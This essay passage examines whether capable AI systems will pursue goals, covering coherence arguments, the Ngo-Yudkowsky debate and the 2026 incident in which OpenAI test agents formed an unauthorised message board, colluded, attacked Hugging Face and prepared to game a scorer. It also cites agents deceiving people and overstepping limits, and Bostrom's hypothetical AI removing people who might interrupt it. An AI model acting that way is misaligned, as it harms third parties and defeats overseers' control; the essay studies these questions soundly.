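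According to Gwern, YouTube moved from predicting which video a person would watch next to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning, which takes into account the later effects of those recommendations. The lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". This system's choices do concern the world, because the developers rewarded it for what people went on to do.

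A system that only answers questions but plans its own research falls between these two, and it is the case that worries people most. Gwern quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which such a system, looking for a way to reach an answer in time, considers acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it. To do this, the system needs a model of the world that includes its own hardware and the people nearby, the freedom to consider plans that affect them, and some way to carry those plans out. Attention involves none of these, but web access and a budget for experiments bring a system much closer to having them. Each kind of choice therefore needs its own argument that a system "good at choosing computations" will also be one that "has aims about the world", and Gwern's list doesn't provide one. Drexler's separate AI services and Yoshua Bengio's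 "Scientist AI" are both attempts to build capable AI without such aims.

Gwern calls Google Maps itself a "secret agent" because Google presumably tests changes on its users constantly to increase traffic and advertising revenue, drivers follow the directions, and the resulting traffic data go back to the company. This fairly describes the company and its software together, but the route planner itself only scores routes. The pressure to increase revenue comes from the people and experiments around it.

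### Acting without aims of its own

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build agents, including ones that drive cars, trade shares and write code, and he doesn't argue that a person must always approve what they do. But he disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. He compares a model trained to predict text to a forklift, which does the heavy lifting for whoever operates it. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation in a system such as GPT-3.5 went into training by prediction. A little further training and some instructions then turn the model into a chatbot or a trading agent. Developers rely on prediction, he argues, because they couldn't run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every one.

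If Barak is right, the fourth step of Gwern's second argument is doubtful, because most of the agent's intelligence came from predicting fixed text. A system could also act competently even though most of it has no aims. Others replied, correctly, that anyone can turn such a predictor into an agent quite easily and that competition gives them a reason to, but Barak had already granted this.

A better objection is that the share of computation is a poor guide to a system's aims, because a small amount of training can change what the system uses its knowledge for. The 99.9% figure also comes from an older generation of models, and developers have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. Barak's picture weakens the idea that a system must have goals of its own to become intelligent, but it offers less reassurance about what the finished agent will do.

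### Agents in use in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's prediction that companies would build agents has held up well. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from the companies. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. Like Gwern, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

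Customers have followed more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which covers the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of companies about AI, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Large organisations supplied 36% of these, so the overall share works out at about 28%.

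Use within companies is still limited. In IDM, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A chart in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* shows that technology companies led a year earlier, with 24% of their respondents using agents in software engineering. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies use agents less where mistakes do more damage. Programmers can test code automatically and undo a bad change, while a mistake on a production line may ruin physical goods. But the manufacturing figure could mislead, because few managers would count factory robots as AI agents. As Yudkowsky pointed out, these robots have acted without needing permission for decades.

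These numbers are also weak evidence for the economic argument in other ways. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling an agent, and an agent that drafts a change for an engineer to approve is closer to Karnofsky's tool. There is also little sign yet that firms without agents are losing to firms that have them. According to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*, 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show what agents contributed.

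OpenAI's own measurements are better evidence of whether agents still need people. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. That figure excludes failed attempts and comes from a leading developer whose staff know the systems well. On work of that length, agents without people would still be "considerably worse", which is the exception Gwern allowed for. However, OpenAI's staff were supervising agents, stepping in when something went wrong rather than approving every action, whereas Karnofsky's tool would have left the actions to people.

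## Whether rational consistency implies goals

Some researchers think that capable AI would end up pursuing goals even if nobody found agents more profitable than tools. They start from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off for certain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader one dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

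Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky described one with pizza toppings and a penny in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with a version in which somebody has circular preferences among three Californian cities and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The full coherence argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
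2. A system much more capable than people won't follow dominated strategies that people can spot, because it would have spotted them too.
3. To people, such a system will therefore look as if it is maximising expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility has goals and pursues them.
5. Very capable systems will therefore pursue goals.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all would then protect those functions from modification. He called such tendencies drives because they would be present unless somebody deliberately counteracted them.

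### What the theorem proves

The best-known mathematical result here comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, and it assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
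- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a way to assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. The continuity axiom lets us find these numbers. Suppose a car is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 30% chance of the car, the bicycle is worth 0.3. A 50% chance of the bicycle is then worth 0.15, so the agent will prefer a 20% chance of the car, which is worth 0.2.

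People often violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

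The theorem doesn't show that people who violate its axioms will lose money. Showing that requires a separate argument for each axiom, and the circular trades above cover only transitivity. The theorem also leaves open what the agent values and whether it calculates anything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Leaving aside options too large for the money he has left, either his decisions fit some constant price per life or he could save more people with the same money. He may never have thought of a price, and if he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his decisions equally well. But the example assumes that he wants to save lives.

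### A utility function for every behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the fourth step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can depend on the whole history of the world and not just the outcome. His example gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what it would in fact do given the history so far, and 0 otherwise.

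Take a robot that only twitches. If it twitches left, left and then right, it scores 3, and any other three movements would score 2 or less. The robot therefore maximises its utility function perfectly. Nobody can pump money out of it either, since it has no preferences to exploit. An agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" passes as well. (MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has a similar weakness.)

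The agent that paid three dollars to go in a circle also counts as rational under this construction, because it might have wanted that exact series of trades. People often have preferences of this kind, so the explanation is less contrived than it sounds. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they started, and we don't think the airline has exploited them.

Shah argues that the twitching robot could, in principle, be intelligent. It might predict the world very accurately and know how to change it, without any of this affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about builders and can't be derived from the mathematics. He also notes that Omohundro's paper defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro's argument therefore concerns what a goal-seeking system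 would become, and it can't show that a system will have goals.

The obvious repair, which isn't quite enough, is to add that the system cares only about outcomes, meaning the state the world ends up in, and not about its own actions or the route. The agent that went in a circle then counts as inconsistent, since it could have kept both A and its three dollars. But the twitching robot still counts as consistent, because its twitching leaves every atom in some particular place, and a utility function could give 1 to exactly that arrangement and 0 to all others. So does a system that is indifferent to everything.

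Requiring a simple utility function rules out the first of these. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 random choices between two movements. A utility function that rewards exactly those movements has to list them, which takes 1,000 bits, and the list doesn't help predict movement 1,001. The goal "as much money as possible" takes only a few words to state, and we can predict from it that the system will change what it does if somebody moves the money. We can therefore restore the conclusion by adding the premise that a capable system's choices fit a fairly simple utility function over outcomes, which stays the same as circumstances change and isn't indifferent among the outcomes the system can bring about.

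Shah accepts something close to this. He would expect a system that contained and maximised an explicit utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because the function would have to be relatively simple. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is plausibly that connection. However, the repaired premise nearly defines an agent, so relying on it requires evidence about how developers build and train systems.

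The kind of utility function also affects how much harm an error in it can do. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the result isn't terrible. The usual fear of a slightly wrong utility function applies to functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

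### Consistency as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a system could be coherent without having goals. But she objects that most people want to know what is likely, and an argument can make goals more likely without ruling anything out. She also thinks that a system's coherence depends on its internal preferences, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

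Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. Nothing is wrong if the program wanted that exact sequence. But if it wanted both a good membership and to save money, and weighed these differently each time, it has a reason to change.

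Grace identifies three ways that pressure toward coherence could work. The system might notice the conflict and correct it, its makers or a selection process might favour more coherent versions, or coherent systems might outcompete others. She expects the result to be a less conflicted version of the original system. For example, an agent that will trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal. The more coherent agent also pursues what it wants more forcefully, because it no longer works against itself.

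Reinforcement learning is a fairly direct test of the second route. Suppose a system gets 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A direct path of four steps earns 6 points, and the same path with a three-step circle added earns 3, so training makes the circle less likely. The system doesn't have to notice the circle or want to stop making it. Since the points depend mostly on where the system ends up, this kind of training also favours the outcome-based preferences that Shah's robot lacks.

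But training discourages only waste that lowers the system's score. A circle can persist if it carries no penalty or appears only in situations the system never met in training. This fits the finding by Arghal and colleagues that their language model often picked up a useless key when the detour carried no penalty.

Training a model to predict text can reward it for reproducing people's inconsistent choices. If 60% of the people in the training text choose inconsistently on the Allais problem, a model that gives their answer a probability of 60% gets a lower penalty than one that always answers consistently. The model's predictions become more accurate, but the preferences it reproduces can remain as inconsistent as those of the people who wrote the text.

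Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still make incoherent choices in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years. A system with nothing like preferences might not be under this pressure at all, although its makers could still have reasons to change it.

### Gaps in preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first step of the coherence argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People who make the argument often cite theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but those show only that an agent that satisfies their axioms has a utility function. They don't show that an agent that violates the axioms will follow a dominated strategy. Thornley thinks that one kind of violation, a gap in preferences, needn't lead the agent to follow one.

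Suppose an agent prefers a laboratory job at $60,000 a year to the same job at $59,000, but has no preference between either of these and a job teaching abroad. If the agent were indifferent between teaching and the laboratory job at $60,000, it would prefer teaching to the laboratory job at $59,000. It doesn't, so it has no ranking of teaching against laboratory work, which violates completeness.

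An agent with these preferences can avoid exploitation by following Thornley's rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Without the rule, a trader could get the agent to swap the $60,000 laboratory offer for the teaching job, then swap the teaching job for the laboratory job at $59,000. The agent has no reason to refuse either swap, yet it ends up $1,000 worse off. With the rule, it refuses the $59,000 offer because it has already turned down $60,000, and it keeps the teaching job. It avoids the sure loss without having to rank the two kinds of work.

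One reply is that the rule fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences as it makes choices. After the first swap, the agent acts as if it preferred teaching to the $59,000 job, and each further refusal adds another constraint. This is true of the agent at that moment, but the same agent would accept the $59,000 job if nobody had offered it $60,000 first, so no single ranking of the jobs describes it in both situations.

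John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different answer in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose there are two members and two possible trades, each equally likely to come up. One trade gives the first member 3 units and takes 1 from the second, while the other does the opposite. Each member vetoes the trade that would leave it worse off, so neither trade happens. If both agreed in advance to accept whichever trade came up, each would expect to gain (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 unit. The members therefore have a reason to make this agreement, and once they do, the committee trades like a single agent with a utility function.

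This gives such an agent a reason to close its gaps, but it doesn't show that leaving them open leads to a sure loss, because whichever trade came up, one member would have been better off keeping its veto. The answer also assumes that the gaps come from something like a committee that can make binding agreements, and it is unclear whether a trained network contains anything like that.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a peer-reviewed article in *Philosophical Studies*. He reads it as combining the claim that agents must act as if maximising expected utility to avoid exploitation with the claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks how it fails is instructive for anyone trying to model advanced AI.

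The claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation is also weaker than it sounds, because a system can avoid being exploited in practice without being immune to every conceivable series of trades. If one decision in 10,000 exposed it to the three-dollar money pump, the expected loss would be 0.03 cents per decision, and a developer might reasonably spend nothing on fixing it. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, noting that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that people won't be able to spot the lapses of a system much more capable than they are.

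### Preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tried to find out whether language models have coherent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, telling them to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), so that

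P(prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart and each has a variation of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, and their estimated probability fell below 1% in the largest models. Random answers would produce a circle in 25% of triples, since 2 of the 8 possible answer patterns are circular. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

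This is stronger evidence than fitting a utility function to a twitching robot. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the utility function had only about 1,000 adjustable parameters, so inconsistent answers would have fitted badly. But a model could also give coherent answers because it had learned which outcomes people generally consider better, and that wouldn't show that it cares about any of them.

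The study got the most attention for comparing how models value lives from different countries. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell re-examined this kind of result and found that models' answers to surveys about their values were often unstable under small changes in format. The apparent ranking of nationalities also largely disappeared when they let the model give a neutral answer instead of forcing it to choose.

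A model that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot report a gap in its preferences. The format therefore builds in completeness, the axiom Thornley disputes, which is a serious problem for a claim about coherence. Averaging over both orders can also hide gaps, because a model that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair and looks indifferent, when it may have no view at all. The drop in circular preferences is harder to explain away, but it concerns how models rank sentences when asked, and a model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently without ever acting to bring one about.

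## Whether training on long tasks produces goals

In September 2021, Richard Ngo told Eliezer Yudkowsky that people might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic. A model that ranks outcomes consistently but never acts on its ranking is close to what he had in mind. Yudkowsky thought the usual training methods would produce understanding and agency together, at least in any system able to protect the world from every later AGI. They disagreed about what a system needs to solve hard problems, and AI agents have since provided some evidence.

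### The search inside a plan

Ngo and Yudkowsky began with the difference between solving an intellectual problem and achieving something in the world, and Ngo considered the first less dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He described solving a hard problem as a search in which the system comes up with a candidate solution, predicts the result and scores it. He argued that a system that can search this way for a cure could also search for a way to stop people from switching it off, and that having a person carry out the plan wouldn't change how the system found it.

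Yudkowsky compared this to driving. Training a system to drive red cars very well also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

The argument supports the claim that a plan can be dangerous more directly than the claim that the system behind it has goals. Suppose someone asks for a way to end email spam, and the highest-scoring plan shuts down most of the world's mail servers. That plan would do damage even if the system had no goals and a person typed every command. To conclude that the system itself will pursue goals, we also have to accept that a search built for one purpose will easily come to serve another. Ngo doubted this and suggested, as Alexander's review describes, that an AI could reason about hypothetical situations without becoming an agent.

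Ngo's doubts came partly from how humans got their goals. Our ancestors had to survive all day, while developers train AI on things like questions and text. Evolution did very little to make brains good at science, so Ngo expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He said he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could reason. Later that month, he added in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AIs had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had thought necessary.

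Yudkowsky accepted some of this. He thought a program could plausibly become superhuman at proving theorems without being agentic, because a computer can check a proof and the proof needn't concern the real world. He was more worried about AI that does science, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the world. It may also have to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data it hadn't helped collect might be less dangerous, but he couldn't think of a way to save the world with one.

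Ngo thought that a system could have a limited ability to reason about affecting the world, with the limit depending on its training data. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at them and still forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky replied that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one. If the same factors applied to an AI trained on eight-hour tasks, a tenfold increase would mean tasks of two working weeks, and a hundredfold increase would mean tasks of about five months.

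### Steering around obstacles

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, later argued that success on long tasks and "wanting" are more or less the same thing. He counted a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

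Training that rewards success on longer tasks favours systems that keep returning to their target after hitting an obstacle. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of hitting an obstacle, and the system fails if it can't get past one. A system that can't get past any obstacles completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If it gets past nine in ten, its risk of failing at each step falls to 0.5% and it succeeds 78% of the time. On a 500-step task, that same system would succeed only 8% of the time, and it would have to get past 99 obstacles in 100 to return to 78%.

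Soares called this almost a tautology, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about behaviour during a task. He also claimed, though he said he had even less argument for it, that the system's target needn't be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. Soares thinks an AI that ends up with a different target in this way will treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle.

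Soares's argument gives good reason to expect persistence, but whether a system persists against its own operators depends on what training rewards besides success. Suppose a builder finds the site locked and can get in by either phoning the owner or cutting the lock. Scoring only finished buildings will not teach the builder to phone, and it will favour cutting the lock if that is quicker. If the score also penalises broken locks, and inspectors reliably find them, the builder can become very good at finishing buildings while still accepting that some locks should not be cut.

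### The program around the model

One objection is that a coding agent's persistence may come from the program that runs the model, which keeps prompting it for another command until the tests pass. The program will do this with any model. On this view, the model only answers a series of questions about what to do next, and has no goal of getting the tests to pass.

But the program supplies only the repetition. If the model produces the same broken command every time, the program will run it a hundred times and the task will still fail. The model has to work out what went wrong and find another way. Soares's definition also concerns the behaviour of the whole system, so his argument doesn't depend on which part contains the target.

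Whether the target is in the program's instructions or in the model affects what people can do about it. An engineer can read or change a target in the instructions, or stop the program. The studies of goal drift and of coding models suggest that much of the target was in the model's input text. But training can move some of the persistence into the model. When developers run a model in the program's loop and reward the runs that succeed, they adjust the model's parameters, not the program. The model may then keep looking for a way past obstacles even when the program's instructions don't call for it.

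### Characters and the model that writes them

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer known as janus, argues that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator. It can write the words of an agent without being one, much as a physics engine can compute a missile's path without aiming at anything. On this view, the agents are the characters, and the same model will write a hero or a villain depending on the text so far.

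Chess shows the difference between predicting moves and trying to win. When a model predicts the next move in a weak player's game, the best prediction may be a blunder. Training rewards that prediction even if the model contains enough information to find the winning move. A system with the goal of winning would play the winning move. In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that predictors offered a safe route to powerful AI. He argued that a model would need the general abilities people hoped to avoid in order to predict text about deep or agentic reasoning.

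The simulators view described models like GPT-3 better than it describes current ones. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, to work through long chains of thought before answering. Suppose 30% of the programs in a model's training text would pass a certain test. A model that predicts this text accurately will write a passing program about 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning then rewards the model only for passing, the rate rises toward 100% and the model's output no longer matches what people wrote.

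It is less clear what this training does inside the model. It might mostly select one character, a tireless problem-solver, from the many the model could already write. It might also build a search for high scores that no longer depends on any character. The two look alike on the training tasks but should differ when the surrounding text changes, because a character should change with the text. Some newer models, though not all, picked up goal drift from GPT-4o-mini's runs, which fits the idea of a character. Ngo's condition for being less optimistic has also been only partly met, since models still learn to predict text before they learn from rewards.

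### Whether long tasks produce consistent errors

If training on long tasks gave models a wrong goal, we might expect their failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

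Coding tasks were scored by which automatic tests the model's program passed. Suppose there are ten tests. One model always passes the same eight and fails the other two, so its error is 0.2, all of it bias. Another passes each test 80% of the time. Its error is also 0.2, but bias accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 and variance for the remaining 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half, errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent, although the two halves were about as accurate, so the trend wasn't only due to hard questions taking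 longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

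The measurements are informative, but they don't establish that forecast. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a system can have a tiny error that is almost entirely variance. If the second model in the example passed each test 99% of the time, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.99, which would be little evidence that it can't pursue a goal. He added that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure. In a reply under his post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

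*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open, because the main experiment shows only that longer reasoning and inconsistency are correlated. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this objection. But a run may also be long because the model made an early mistake and spent the rest of the time trying to recover, in which case the length is a result of the inconsistency.

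The measure can also miss a goal that leads to varied mistakes. An AI that cared only about impressing its tester might invent a different wrong answer each time, and the method would count that as variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well, but they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve where developers reward the wrong thing.

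### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way.

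Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up this message board, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They kept going because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check, so the answers would have passed.

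METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Ajeya Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast and was one of METR's investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the incident a major warning shot.

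In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They said they joined because it would help the group, and many showed a general inclination to help their "peers". Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for others. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and commenters on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, praised it for this.

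These errors were much more consistent than those in the Hot Mess study. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, over 90% joined. If joining counts as 1 and the right result is 0, then with 90% joining, the bias part of the error is 0.81 and the variance part 0.09, so the error-incoherence is only 0.1. The comparison is rough because the agents were reading each other's messages, so their attempts weren't independent. Seven hundred agents is also at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, and most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks.

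The evidence has other weaknesses. METR's three investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the rest were a model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent", which METR couldn't question. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it disclosed any removal important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether training on long tasks was responsible. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that some training had taught agents to collaborate, which might explain why they took orders from each other.

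### What the agents' behaviour shows about agency

The incident matters differently for each of the four properties that people call agentic. It shows that a list of the tools a developer provides can be a poor guide to an agent's ability to act. OpenAI gave the agents a way to install software packages, and they used it to communicate and eventually reached another company's servers.

The activity METR studied on the main board is also evidence that agents can work for a long time without supervision. It lasted from 8 to 13 July, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. But part of this persistence came from the board itself. New agents read about projects there and took them over, so the work could continue after the agents that began it had stopped. Activity on Hugging Face fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July.

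The evidence for planning is the strongest. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others and divided the work into several approaches. The agents also prepared for a check that didn't exist, which means they were acting on a prediction about the scorer and not just reacting to failed attempts. This is agentic planning by Carlsmith's definition. The agents also treated the rules of the test as obstacles to passing it, as Soares's argument would lead us to expect.

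Stable aims are much harder to infer. All the agents had received the same kind of task, and trying to pass it explains most of what they did. Some were willing to risk their own tasks for others, which is the best hint of a further aim, but agents that expected to fail anyway had little to lose. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That could be a habit that had proved useful in training rather than a sign of a lasting aim. In a progress report published before the attack, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

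Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling the agents partway through that the test was over and that all of them had passed. If the agents then stopped studying the scorer and helping their peers, the aim had probably come from the task, but if they kept doing either, it had probably come from something else. OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and ended its own researchers' access to it.

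## Proposals for capable AI without aims of its own

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though each had only one small task. Seven years earlier, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* had argued that people could get everything they want from a superhuman AI by combining many limited systems that do small, separate tasks. None of these systems would need a large aim of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has since proposed a single system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

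### General ability from limited services

Drexler starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and calls each one a service. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for a collection of services that covers every task people might want done.

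Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and stops. More knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, but wouldn't give it the goal of influencing what happens afterwards. Drexler expects stronger training to narrow such a system further. If developers reward both quality and efficiency, training penalizes computation used for anything except translating.

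Some of the services develop new ones. When a customer needs something that no existing system can do, these services work out what the customer wants, then build and test a system for it. The collection can therefore learn to do anything an AGI could. AI also speeds up AI research in this picture, but no system has to rewrite itself, because one set of programs builds another.

Drexler allows for agents. He counts a self-driving car as an agent that provides a service, since it drives to a destination somebody else picked. Cars are also an example of how learning can be separate from acting. A thousand cars that send their experience to one development centre gather it a thousand times faster than a single car, and engineers can test each update before any car receives it.

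### Who decides when services build a bridge

Drexler sketches how AI services could divide up an engineering design project. The table applies his scheme to a town that wants a bridge and extends it to construction and maintenance.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Ask what the bridge must carry and point out needs the town forgot | Purpose, location and budget |
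| Specification | Turn the conversation into load limits, clearances and costs | Whether this is what they meant |
| Design | Generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification | Nothing while the search runs |
| Review | Look for flaws and predict what residents would object to | Which design to build, if any |
| Construction | Order materials, run machines and report progress | Permits, payments and whether to continue |
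| Use | Monitor traffic and cracks | When to repair or close the bridge |

The design stage uses the kind of search that worries Yudkowsky, but it ends when the system hands over its designs, and other systems do the building. Like Karnofsky's tool, the system would score each design by what would happen if the town built it, so manipulating the council would not raise a design's score. Drexler warns that competition could undermine this, because the firm with the most seductive advice may win the most customers.

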